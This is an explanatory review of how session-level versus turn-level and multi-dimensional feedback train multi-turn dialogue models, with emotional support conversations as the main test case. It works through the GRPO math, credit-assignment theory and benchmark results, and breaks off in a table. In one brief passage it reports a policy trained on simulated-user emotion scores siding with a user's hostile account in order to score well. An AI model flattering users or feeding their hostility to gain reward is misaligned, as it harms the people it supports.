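# Fine-grained versus single-score feedback for training multi-turn dialogue models

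## How a conversation is scored and how the score trains a model

Chatbots learn much of their manner from feedback on their own output. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers let it write replies, score them, and adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning. Scoring the answer to a single question is fairly simple, since one reply gets one number. Scoring a conversation is harder because it contains many replies of uneven quality and the other person reacts to each of them. Developers can give the whole conversation one number, called a session-level score, or they can give finer feedback through a score for each turn, separate scores for qualities such as empathy and coherence, or a written critique. Finer feedback takes more work to collect, and it is not obvious that it trains better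 models. Researchers now often test this question on emotional support conversations, in which a model talks with someone in distress.

Developers extended reinforcement learning to long conversations gradually. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) dates the first phase to 2022 and 2023, when developers trained a reward model on human preferences to predict how good a reply is, then used it to score single replies of around 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). They next applied reinforcement learning to long chains of mathematical reasoning, and then to tasks of ten to a hundred turns or more. In these longer tasks, the feedback still comes mostly at the end.

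### The training loop

In reinforcement learning terms, a dialogue model is a policy, a rule that picks a reply given the conversation so far. At turn t, the user sends message u_t and the policy replies with y_t. The state is the history h_t = (u_1, y_1, …, u_t), the action is y_t, and the whole conversation is a trajectory. The policy assigns each possible reply a probability, π(y_t | h_t), and samples one according to these probabilities.

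The user's next message depends on what the policy has just written. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence to distinguish interactive tasks from static ones. In a static task, the transcript already exists and the model only writes the next reply. A fixed transcript can't show how the user would have reacted to a different reply, so training by trial and error needs a partner who responds. People are slow and expensive, and a half-trained model should not be trained in conversations with people in real distress. Most experiments therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person.

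In each round of training, the simulated user opens with a problem, the policy replies, and the two continue until the conversation ends. A reward model or an AI judge (a language model that stands in for a human rater) then scores the conversation. The training algorithm converts the score into a signal for each reply and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly. The next round begins with the updated policy.

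The conversion step is where a single score and finer feedback part ways. If the policy earns a reward r_t at each turn, the return at turn t adds up the rewards from there to the end, with later ones at a discount:

R_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a training method for emotional support, uses this definition, which credits a reply for its later effects as well as its immediate ones. Suppose the only reward is a 4 at the end of a six-turn conversation. With γ = 1, every turn has a return of 4. With γ = 0.9, the last turn has a return of 4 and the first has 0.9⁵ × 4, or about 2.4. The first reply gets less credit because it came earlier, regardless of its quality.

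Raw returns make a poor training signal in any case, since a 6 may be a bad result with an easy user and an excellent one with a hard user. Training algorithms subtract a baseline, roughly what the policy could have expected from that position. The difference is the advantage, and it sets the update:

change in parameters ∝ sum over turns of A_t × ∇ log π(y_t | h_t)

The second factor is the direction of change in the policy that makes reply y_t more probable. The policy moves in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly it moves. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which turns should have a large advantage and whether it should be positive or negative.

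### GRPO on four conversations

The older standard algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), estimates its baseline with a second network, usually about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and lets the group's own average serve as the baseline:

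A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Take four conversations, A to D, that the policy holds with the same simulated user about the same problem. Suppose an AI judge gives them 4, 4, 7 and 9 out of 10. The mean is 6. The squared deviations are 4, 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.12. Conversations A and B each get an advantage of −0.94, C gets +0.47 and D gets +1.41. Every token that the policy wrote in a conversation then receives that conversation's number. (The full objective also limits how much a change in any token's probability can count in one update, and it penalises drift away from a reference model.)

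If all four conversations get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Because of the division, scores of 4, 4, 5 and 5 produce the same advantages (−1 and +1) as scores of 1, 1, 9 and 9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts whose scores vary little. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but this gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few attempts succeed.

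A more serious problem for dialogue is that every turn gets the same score. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *EIBench*, a benchmark for managing a user's emotions, that one conversation may contain both replies that improve the user's state and replies that worsen it, and that standard GRPO gives them all equal credit. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works on shorter trajectories. The approximation gets worse over a long task, where one wrong step at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

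A model can still learn from a single score per conversation. Over thousands of conversations, a good opening question should appear more often in high-scoring conversations than in low-scoring ones, and the undeserved penalties partly cancel out. The single score is a noisier training signal, but theorists have proved, under certain assumptions, a limit on how much extra data it requires.

*DeepSeekMath* also tested a finer-grained version of GRPO. A reward model scores each step of a solution, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the steps still to come. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version beat the one that scored only the final answer on two mathematics benchmarks. The result only suggests that finer scoring might help in dialogue, because a consoling remark is not clearly right or wrong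 the way a step in a proof is.

### What "fine-grained" can mean

Researchers call feedback "fine-grained" when it differs from a single score in timing, in the number of qualities it covers, or in form. A scheme can be fine-grained in one of these respects and coarse in another.

*CM2* (2026), which trains models to use software tools over several turns, shows the difference in timing most clearly. A judge marks each turn against a weighted checklist, and two versions of the method use those marks differently. One averages them over the whole conversation and computes one advantage from the result, so it trains on a session-level score even though the marks are detailed. The other adds up the marks within each turn and compares the total with those for the same-numbered turn in other conversations, so it trains on turn-level rewards.

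Scores for separate qualities can just as easily be merged before they reach the model. Zhang and colleagues describe the user's state by three unmet needs, for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. They combine these into a single distance from the point where all needs are met, √(x² + y² + z²), and reward a reply by how much it shortens that distance. Suppose the needs stand at (4, 4, 2), a distance of 6. A reply that cuts the cognitive need to 2 brings the distance down to about 4.9, for a reward of about 1.1. A reply that cuts the affective need to 2 instead earns the same reward. The model receives feedback at every turn, the finest timing used in this field, but the reward does not indicate which need the reply reduced.

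A multi-dimensional reward gives separate scores for separate qualities, such as coherence and empathy, of a single reply or a whole conversation. An aggregation rule combines these scores into the one number used for training. With a plain average, a 9 for coherence can offset a 1 for empathy. *FACES* (2026), a multimodal method for emotional support, scores each reply on five dimensions and combines the scores with a non-compensatory rule, which prevents a high score on one dimension from making up for a low score on another. It then applies each dimension's advantage to the part of the output that the dimension concerns.

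Feedback can take the form of a number or text. In *MulFeRL* (2026), which trains models on reasoning problems, a language model reads a batch of failed attempts and writes a short critique. The critique identifies the earliest mistake, quotes where it occurs and suggests a correction without giving away the answer. Verbal feedback can cover any quality and point to any moment. It can also be useless, as with "be more empathetic" at the end of a long conversation, and the GRPO formula can't use a critique directly.

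### Emotional support conversation

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined the task in its current form. A person arrives with a problem, a negative emotion and an intensity for that emotion from 1 to 5, none of which the supporter knows in advance. The supporter tries to reduce the intensity in three stages: exploration (finding out what the problem is), comforting, and action (helping the person find a way to cope). The scheme comes from Clara Hill's helping skills theory, but the paper replaces Hill's middle stage, insight, with comforting because it is risky for untrained supporters to reinterpret someone's feelings.

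Their dataset, ESConv, contains 1,053 conversations between paid online workers, averaging 29.8 messages each. (Later papers give a larger count; *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) has 1,300.) Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. Before writing each message, the supporter picked one of eight strategies:

- question: ask for information that helps the person spell out the problem
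- restatement or paraphrasing: put what the person wrote more concisely
- reflection of feelings: describe the feelings the person seems to have
- self-disclosure: share a similar experience or emotion
- affirmation and reassurance: point to the person's strengths and encourage them
- providing suggestions: propose a change, without telling the person what to do
- information: offer facts, resources or answers
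- others: greetings and anything else

The conversations in ESConv are peer support. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of synthetic counselling dialogues, points out that ESConv's supporters are not crisis counsellors and that professional norms discourage some of what they do, such as self-disclosure.

The dataset also contains two kinds of feedback. During the chat, the person seeking help rated the supporter's helpfulness from one to five stars after every two messages from the supporter. After the chat, they rated their own emotional intensity, the supporter's empathy and the relevance of the replies once each. Average emotional intensity fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. Some of that drop comes from selection, because Liu and colleagues used a drop of at least one point as one of their criteria for keeping a conversation.

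The order of strategies matters in this task, as well as the content of replies. Supporters in ESConv mostly ask questions early and make suggestions late. Liu and colleagues tested whether order matters by having people chat with two versions of a small dialogue model, one that predicted a suitable strategy before each reply and one that picked strategies at random in the same overall proportions. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the first version 56 times and the second 36 times, with 8 ties. They also preferred the first version's suggestions, by 48 to 27. It led by 47 to 39 on comforting, but that gap could be due to chance.

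An opening question therefore relieves little distress on its own and gets much of its value from what it makes possible later. It draws out the detail that lets a suggestion fit the person eight messages later, and a supporter who skips it may not notice the harm until that suggestion fails. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, built part of this into a reward by comparing the emotional tone of a reply with that of the user's next message. That comparison looks only one message ahead, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, argue that a strategy's effect may emerge only after several turns. In one of their cases, a user is angry about a roommate's mess but hates confrontation. A baseline model offers solutions in its first two replies,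 and an AI judge scores its four turns 0.55, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.65. The model they trained waits to offer solutions until the user says that maybe they need to speak up, and it scores 0.68, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.86. They picked the case themselves, so it illustrates the mechanism but does little to show how common it is.

### Two conversations that both score 4

Suppose a user is upset after a presentation at work went badly. Conversations A and B from the GRPO calculation both start from this situation and last six turns.

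In conversation A, the policy opens well by asking what happened. The user writes that they lost their thread halfway through their talk. The policy's second reply tells them to rehearse aloud, bring cue cards and breathe slowly. This is sound advice, but the user didn't ask for it, and their messages get shorter. The policy goes back to questions and reflection, and does this competently, but the user never mentions that their manager stepped in and finished the talk for them, which was what hurt most.

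In conversation B, the policy's first three replies are attentive questions, and the user brings up the manager. The fourth reply is that everyone has bad days and nobody will remember this one by next week. The user answers that it doesn't feel that way. The fifth reply repeats the point more cheerfully, and the sixth offers the tips about rehearsal, which might have been welcome by then if the user had still been interested.

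Both faults occur in real models. *What to take up from the patient's talk?*, a study of psychiatric intake interviews, cites warnings in the teaching literature that early advice can be intrusive when the doctor has not made time to listen. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four models from 2025 advise simulated relatives of people newly diagnosed with dementia. All four gave premature advice, averaging between 0.7 and 4.3 times per conversation. False reassurance, the closest category in their count to the fourth reply in conversation B, was rarer: two models never gave it, and the other two gave it less than once in three conversations. The exact rates mean little because the study used seven conversations per model and one AI judge, but the two faults clearly do not rise and fall together.

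Here are made-up scores out of 10 for each turn of the two conversations.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (premature advice) | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B (dismissal) | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A judge who scored qualities instead might give A a 5 for empathy, a 1 for strategy and a 6 for coherence, and give B a 1 for empathy, a 5 for strategy and a 6 for coherence. Both sets of scores average 4 as well.

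With a session-level score, GRPO gives every reply in both conversations an advantage of −0.94, regardless of how each conversation failed. The update therefore discourages the good opening question in A as strongly as the list of tips, and the three patient turns in B as strongly as the brush-off that wasted them.

Turn-level rewards can give replies in the same conversation different advantages. If the second replies in the four conversations score 1, 6, 6 and 7, the list of tips in A gets an advantage of −1.71 and the second reply in B gets +0.43. If the fourth replies score 4, 0, 8 and 8, the fourth reply in A gets −0.30 and the dismissal in B gets −1.51. Scores for individual qualities would also distinguish the two conversations, showing that A failed on strategy and B on empathy, but they wouldn't identify the turn where either failure happened.

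These scores are convenient, but they can miss a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. An AI judge that saw only the list of tips might well give it an 8, since the advice is good and the harm shows only in the shorter messages that follow. The scores are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues point out that conversations with the same simulated user usually diverge from the first turn, so by turn 2 the four replies are to different messages, some easier to answer than others.

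*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) reports a case close to the example, in which different policies talk to the same simulated user from the same starting mood. One repeats broad relationship advice, and the user's emotion score ends at 45. Another, trained on emotion scores from simulated users, sides with the user's hostile account of the quarrel, and the score drops to 10. The final scores rank the two conversations, but a developer who saw only 45 and 10 could not tell that the first policy needs to listen for detail and the second needs to stop encouraging the user's hostility.

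Invented scores and single cases cannot settle whether any of this matters for training, and other kinds of evidence can each establish different things. A theorem can show what a single score must lose, or need not lose, under stated assumptions, but real conversations may not meet those assumptions. Benchmarks and records of deployed chatbots can reveal whether models with similar overall scores fail in different ways, but not whether finer feedback would fix those failures. Annotation studies measure how far people and AI judges agree on the finer scores, and where they disagree badly, the scores provide little reliable signal for training. Showing that finer feedback produces a better dialogue model requires a controlled experiment that changes only the feedback and keeps the starting model, data and budget the same. Even then, the result depends on the test, which often relies on another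 simulated user and another AI judge.

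## What theory says a single score loses

The case for turn-level rewards begins with noise. Suppose a conversation has T turns, each reply y_t earns its own reward r_t, and no reply affects any other turn. Measure every reward from its average, so that r_t has a mean of zero and a variance of s², and write g_t for ∇ log π(y_t | h_t), the direction that favours y_t. With turn-level rewards, the update for turn t is r_t × g_t. With a session-level score, the developer knows only the total, and the update is

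(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) × g_t = r_t × g_t + (sum of the other T − 1 rewards) × g_t

The last term averages to zero because the other rewards don't depend on y_t, so over enough conversations both kinds of feedback push the policy in the same direction. But in any one conversation, the last term can be large. The variances of independent rewards add, so the number multiplying g_t has variance T × s² under a session-level score and s² under turn-level rewards.

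If s = 2 and an opening question earns 1 point more than an opening list of tips, a developer with turn-level rewards needs 32 conversations of each kind to measure that gap with a standard error of half a point. With session-level scores, the same precision takes 192 of each kind if the conversations last six turns, and 960 if they last thirty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, since it shrinks the gap and the noise by the same factor. In a small batch, the noise can be larger than the gap. *RTPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, notes that the update for a turn can even go in the wrong direction when a trajectory's score depends mostly on earlier states and later chance. The good opening question in conversation A got a wrong-direction update of this kind.

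The toy model exaggerates somewhat because its total grows with the number of turns, while a real session-level score stays within a fixed range, such as 1 to 10. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, work out the bounded case. They call a turn routine if the choice of action there doesn't change the probability of any final score, and critical if it does. A routine turn adds nothing to the average update under either kind of feedback. With perfect turn-level advantages it also adds no noise, because its advantage is zero. Under a session-level score, the conversation's advantage still multiplies the routine reply's gradient, so each routine turn adds noise to the update.

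In their analysis, the share of turns that are critical, ρ, matters more than the length of the conversation. As routine turns are added to a fixed number of critical ones, the signal-to-noise ratio of turn-level training, relative to trajectory-level training, grows in proportion to 1/√ρ. If errors in the turn-level advantages add noise of variance σ² per turn, it grows only in proportion to 1/√(ρ + σ²). With one critical turn in 51, and ignoring constants, the factor is about 7 when the advantages are error-free but below 2 when σ² = 0.25.

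Pernot and Retault checked the formula on a small transformer that walks through a branching maze, where some doors matter and others lead to identical rooms. When one choice in 51 mattered, the turn-level signal was 17.4 times as clean as the trajectory-level one, compared with 2.3 times when every choice mattered. Training speed differed much less. The trajectory-level learner needed about twice as many training steps when one choice in 51 mattered, and about the same number when every choice did.

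They ran no experiments on language-model agents, and ρ for a support conversation is unknown. Greetings and acknowledgements are probably routine. But most replies in conversations A and B change what the user says next. If that is typical, ρ is high and the noise argument for turn-level rewards is fairly weak.

### Many splits fit the same total

Noise goes away with more data. A separate problem is that a single total doesn't show which turns earned it. The turn scores of conversation A (7, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 4) add up to 24, but so do six 4s. So do 1, 7, 4, 5, 4 and 3, which would make the list of tips the best reply in the conversation instead of the worst. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, there are 67,662 ways to reach 24 in six turns.

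Other conversations can narrow this down if we assume that each type of turn is worth the same wherever it occurs. Suppose a question is always worth q points and a piece of advice a points. A conversation with four questions and two pieces of advice totals 24, and one with five questions and one piece of advice totals 27. Then 4q + 2a = 24 and 5q + a = 27, which gives q = 5 and a = 2. The developer has recovered turn-level values without asking anyone to score a turn. This also requires varied data. If every conversation had four questions and two pieces of advice, even a million of them would leave q and a undetermined.

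Some ambiguity survives even unlimited data. Give each situation in a conversation a number Φ, with Φ = 0 at the start and at the end, and change the rewards as follows:

new r_t = r_t + Φ(situation after the turn) − Φ(situation before the turn)

Let Φ be 3 once the user has brought up what really hurts, and 0 before that. The reply that draws this out earns 3 extra points and the last reply loses 3, so the total stays the same. In conversations where the user never opens up, no rewards change. Theorists call this change potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that exact totals determine the step rewards only up to potential shaping, except that rewards for exchanges that can never occur can take any value.

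Shaping of this kind is mostly harmless because it never changes which policy is best over a whole conversation. But an algorithm that considers only the immediate reward would learn to encourage the user to say more under one split and not under the other. The lack of constraint on rewards for exchanges that never occur is more worrying in practice. If a simulated user never gets angry, its conversations don't constrain the rewards for replies to anger, so a policy that later meets angry people has no reliable guidance.

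Using comparisons instead of scores can lose other information. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that when episodes vary in length, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy without changing people's predicted preferences. Suppose raters compare six-turn excerpts of dialogue. An extra point per turn cancels out of each comparison, but it raises the total reward of a long conversation more than that of a short one. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the policy should end the conversation or prolong it.

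### Why totals can be enough

The example with q and a is a small version of a general method. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, start with n recorded trajectories, each labeled only with its total reward. From a set R of candidate reward models, they use least squares to pick the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. They then fill in the missing step rewards with this model and run any algorithm that requires step rewards on the completed data.

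Their main theorem bounds the error of this procedure. Let J(π) be the true average total of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average total according to the fitted reward model. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × T^(3/2) × √( C(π) × log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here T is the number of steps, or horizon, and |R| is the number of candidate models, one of which must be correct. C(π) measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, of how often π reaches a pair to how often the policy that produced the data did. Standard guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on the same kind of coverage, so learning from outcomes is statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in the horizon.

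Researchers had expected much worse because they measured coverage over whole trajectories. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give a certain reply at each of thirty turns. A conversation with those replies is then 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely under the new policy, even though the ratio measured at each turn can be as low as 2.

The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. The fitted model might overrate an early reply by 3 points and underrate a later one by 3, and still get every recorded total right. A new policy could then give the overrated reply, skip the underrated one and look 3 points better than it is. This can't happen on a large scale, because the theorem assumes that what follows a situation doesn't depend on how the conversation got there (the Markov property). Suppose the accumulated error varied among recorded conversations that reach the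 same situation, such as the user having just mentioned the manager. Later errors could not reliably offset it, and some of the totals would be badly wrong. A good fit on the totals therefore requires the accumulated error to be nearly the same for every route into the situation.

This holds for every situation the old policy visited often, and good coverage means the new policy rarely visits others. The new policy's errors therefore cancel from one situation to the next over the conversation, as the old policy's did. The fixed number attached to each situation corresponds to Φ, so the remaining errors are close to the harmless reshuffling that Skalse and colleagues describe.

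In dialogue, the Markov property holds trivially if the state is the entire conversation so far, which is how dialogue models usually define it. But then hardly any two conversations share a state after the first few messages. Jia and colleagues note the same difficulty for language models that treat each token as an action. The last state contains the whole trajectory, so coverage by step becomes coverage by trajectory, with its factors in the billions. This also weakens the guarantee for step scores, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either kind of feedback here. It is informative only if a short summary of the conversation (the user's mood, what they have disclosed, what the policy has already suggested) captures everything that matters for the rest.

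Two methods that are equivalent up to polynomial factors can still need very different amounts of data. In the bound above, n has to grow with T³, so going from six turns to thirty multiplies the data requirement by 125. The bound is an upper limit, and the actual requirement may be far lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies the related problem of learning to check chains of reasoning, and calculates that labeling each step reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

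The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded conversations, but most dialogue training collects new ones as the policy changes. For that case, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that a method given only outcomes needs at most about T times as many episodes as a standard method given step rewards, if some fixed set of data could cover every policy under consideration reasonably well.

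Without such coverage, the gap can be exponential. They construct two-step problems whose rewards depend on d features. A learner needs roughly d² episodes if it sees step rewards, but a number that grows exponentially in d if it sees only outcomes. They also show that a learner can fail completely if it first fits a split of the total rewards across steps and then uses that split to guide exploration, because it may get stuck collecting data that never correct the split. This result is relevant to methods that learn to split a conversation's score over its turns, although the worst case may not be common in practice.

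### When the score is a thumbs-up

All of this assumes that the developer sees the total itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies learners that receive one piece of feedback for each of m equal segments of an episode, where m = 1 means a single score. It measures regret, the reward a learner misses out on while learning. Regret hardly depends on m when the feedback is the sum of the rewards in a segment, but when the feedback is only a yes or no, the bounds on regret contain the factor exp(T × r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest reward for one step.

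With 24 steps and r_max = 1, that factor is about 160,000 for a single verdict on the whole episode, about 20 for four verdicts and less than 2 for a verdict on every step. The factor is so large for a single verdict because the verdict saturates. A long conversation with many good replies gets a thumbs-up almost regardless of one bad reply, so the verdict contains almost no information about that reply. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments with 1 to 24 segments. More segments reduced regret substantially under yes-or-no feedback but only mildly under sum feedback. Uneven segments did worse than equal ones, especially when one of them was very long.

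The result for sums is consistent with the calculation at the start of this section, where turn-level rewards cut the noise by a factor of T, because the algorithms differ. The learners in the result for sums fit step values to all the totals jointly, as in the example with q and a, while GRPO multiplies every reply by its own conversation's score.

### A policy's advantage as a turn-level reward

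A developer with session-level scores and a simulated user can also produce turn-level rewards without fitting a split of the score across turns. The developer chooses any policy μ, such as the model before training, has it finish the conversation many times from a given point h, and averages the final scores to get the value V(h). Repeating this after adding a particular reply y at that point gives Q(h, y). The reply's advantage, A(h, y) = Q(h, y) − V(h), is how much it raises or lowers the average final score under μ.

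Jia and colleagues prove that these advantages can serve as process rewards, whichever policy μ is. The proof rests on an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

J(π) − J(μ) = average, over conversations held by π, of the sum of A(h_t, y_t)

Since J(μ) is a constant, a policy that maximises the summed advantages also maximises the true score. Given coverage, small errors in the estimated advantages lower that score by at most a proportional amount. Some developers use Q as a step reward instead, but Jia and colleagues prove that this can produce a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a third of the scale.

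For example, suppose a conversation has two turns and μ starts by giving tips. The conversation then scores 6 whatever the second reply is. If the policy starts with a question instead, the user talks more openly. The best second reply is then to listen, which scores 10, but μ would dismiss the user, which scores 0.

| Replies | Final score | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips, then anything | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
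| Question, then listening | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | −6 + 10 = +4 |
| Question, then brush-off | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −6 + 0 = −6 |

Summing Q counts the same good prospects once per turn, so the safe opening ranks first. Summing the advantages puts the three conversations in the right order, and each sum equals the final score minus 6, the score μ would have got. *TRACE* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, uses a similar property. It credits each turn with the change in estimated value, so the total depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends, and adding pointless steps doesn't raise it.

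Any other turn-level reward has to meet the same condition. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state in *Agentic In-Context Learning* that, in every situation, the actions with the highest summed step rewards must be among those that lead to the best final outcome. They single out scores that depend only on the latest message as likely to violate this condition, since earlier evidence may change an action's value. An 8 given to the list of tips on its own would be such a score.

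The method requires extra computation, since eight continuations at each of six turns add up to 48 partial conversations for every complete one. The advantages are computed from averages of the final scores, so they are only as good as those scores and reflect only what the session-level scorer already judged.

### What the theorem leaves out

Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice "likely stems from algorithmic limitations", which a developer may be unable to avoid. The theorem bounds the number of conversations needed by a learner that fits step rewards to totals. It doesn't bound how many updates GRPO needs or address how well GRPO performs with groups of four.

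The theorem also assumes that the total score is the sum of the true step rewards, within the error the bound allows. If an AI judge adds 2 points to any conversation that ends warmly, the fitted model will credit warm endings with 2 points, and more data will only make that estimate more precise. A judge who marks the whole conversation down for one cruel remark violates the assumption in another way, because no sum of separate turn values describes that judgement well. Turn-level scores have their own biases, and the theorem doesn't show which are worse.

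Finally, the reward in the theorem is one number per step. Conversations A and B both averaged 4 across empathy, strategy and coherence. A developer who wants to maximise the plain average loses nothing by reporting only that. But if the developer later decides that empathy should count double, A (5, 1 and 6) scores 4.25 and B (1, 5 and 6) scores 3.25, and these scores can't be calculated from the averages alone. Step values recovered from the averages lack the same information, which is one reason experimenters who use weighted sums have to choose the weights carefully.

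### Comparing whole conversations

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that turn-level scores can be worse than a judgement of the whole conversation, not just unnecessary. A price that seems too high may be part of a car dealer's strategy for getting a better sale. Users usually want a chatbot to answer a query directly, but a clarifying question is better if the chatbot lacks the necessary information. A rater choosing between the answer and the question can't tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot uses that response.

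They therefore ask which of two complete conversations is better. Their algorithm, MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), needs a preference model, which predicts the probability that a judge would prefer one conversation to the other. In each round, the policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and the preference model compares them. A second network learns to estimate, partway through a conversation, how likely the finished conversation is to beat one of the policy's own. From these estimates comes Q(h, y), the prospect of winning after reply y, less a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref. In its exact form, the update is

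new π(y | h) ∝ π_ref(y | h)^(αη) × π(y | h)^(1 − αη) × exp(η × Q(h, y))

where η is the learning rate and α the strength of the pull towards the reference. Replies that improve the chance of winning become more probable, and the first two factors keep the policy near the reference and near its previous version. As the policy improves, so does its opponent, since the opponent is the policy itself. Lang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, with a separate table entry for every situation, this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time once the penalty is included.

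MTPO assigns credit to individual turns using coarse feedback. The judge gives one verdict per pair of conversations, and the second network turns those verdicts into a separate advantage for each turn.

The main experiment, now of historical interest, had a small language model teach a topic to a simulated student with its own learning preferences. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the training conversations and supplied the preferences. For comparison, Lang and colleagues trained models on choices between two replies at a single turn. In one version, the judge estimated how the replies would affect the overall conversation. In the other, the conversation continued to its end from each reply, and the judge compared the results.

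With a smaller model as the final judge, MTPO won about 61% of comparisons against the better algorithm trained on the first kind of turn-level choice, and 60% against its counterpart trained on the second. The variant MTPO-τ, which plays against a blend of the policy and the reference, won 65% and 63%. When Gemini Ultra judged the strongest candidates, MTPO-τ beat the turn-level model in 72% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and more than 93% at 3 billion. A conventional reward model trained on whole conversations also beat the turn-level model, winning 55% of comparisons at the smaller size and 82% at the larger.

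In a second experiment, the policy sold cars to a simulated customer, with the sale price as the reward. Training directly on the price gave an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO did almost as well from comparisons alone, at 57.1. When both methods had to rely on models trained on recorded preferences, MTPO scored 58.6, while training with a conventional reward model scored 53.2.

The percentages overstate the teaching experiment's evidence against turn-level rewards. Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and judged the largest wins, and no human raters took part. The version in which the judge saw both continuations is the fairer test, because its turn-level choices did reflect delayed effects. The turn-level version still lost, and the two-turn example suggests why. When the tips score 0 and the question scores −6, an algorithm that treats each turn as a separate problem picks the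 tips and never learns that listening would have earned 10. The theorem about advantages requires maximising their sum over the whole conversation. Lang and colleagues add that advantage estimates go out of date, because they describe how the old policy would have continued.

### Information or optimisation?

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once one asks whether the finer feedback could, in principle, be derived from the existing session-level scores or from more scores of the same kind. If it could, the dispute is about optimisation, which includes the noise from giving every turn the same score and the choice between a fitted split, rollouts and a value network. The results of Jia and colleagues and of Pernot and Retault are compatible because the first concerns what a good algorithm could extract from totals, while the second concerns what a trajectory-level algorithm wastes.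 Turn-level credit can speed up training in such cases, but a better algorithm or a larger budget might do as well.

Other disputes are about missing information, which no algorithm can recover. An average of several qualities doesn't contain the separate scores, and a thumbs-up for a long conversation contains very little information about any one reply. Finer feedback can lose information too. Lang and colleagues argue that a rater who stops reading at turn 2 misses the later evidence of what that turn did. The stars that people in ESConv gave after every two messages add information about that moment, but they were also given before the rest of the conversation took place.

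Experiments often change both the information in the feedback and how credit is assigned to turns. If a developer replaces one score per conversation with an AI judge's score for every turn, and the policy improves, the cause may be the judge's extra observations or the more precise credit assignment. Separating these causes requires using the same underlying signal for both per-turn and per-conversation feedback, as one comparison in *MICA* does.

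## Do single scores hide different failures? Evidence from benchmarks and deployed chatbots

Averaging several qualities into one score loses no information if those qualities always rise and fall together, for example, if every model that showed more empathy also chose better strategies. Researchers can check whether this is true of real models, without training any, by measuring several qualities separately and comparing them with the overall score.

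### Six ways to lose track of a conversation

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) reviewed failures of a large Chinese chatbot, sorted them into six recurring kinds, and wrote 209 artificial conversations in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long and testing for one kind. In one, the user mentions early on that there is cat hair all over the couch, then chats for some forty turns about skincare, television and yoga before asking for ten easy flowers for the home, such as lilies, which are lethal to cats. A list that included lilies would look fine to a judge who read only the last message.

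Ye and colleagues fixed the correct answer and a weighted checklist for each task before they added the small talk, so the small talk couldn't change what counted as correct. A model's score is the weighted share of checklist items it meets. In three of the six dimensions, a reply that gets the main point wrong scores zero. A program checks the replies in one dimension, and three AI judges check the other five. The table shows results for three of the 22 model configurations they tested in mid-2026, along with the highest score in each dimension.

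| Dimension | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory (using a fact mentioned once in passing) | 68.0 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Precise execution (following dozens of instructions, some revised) | 84.4 | 80.1 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
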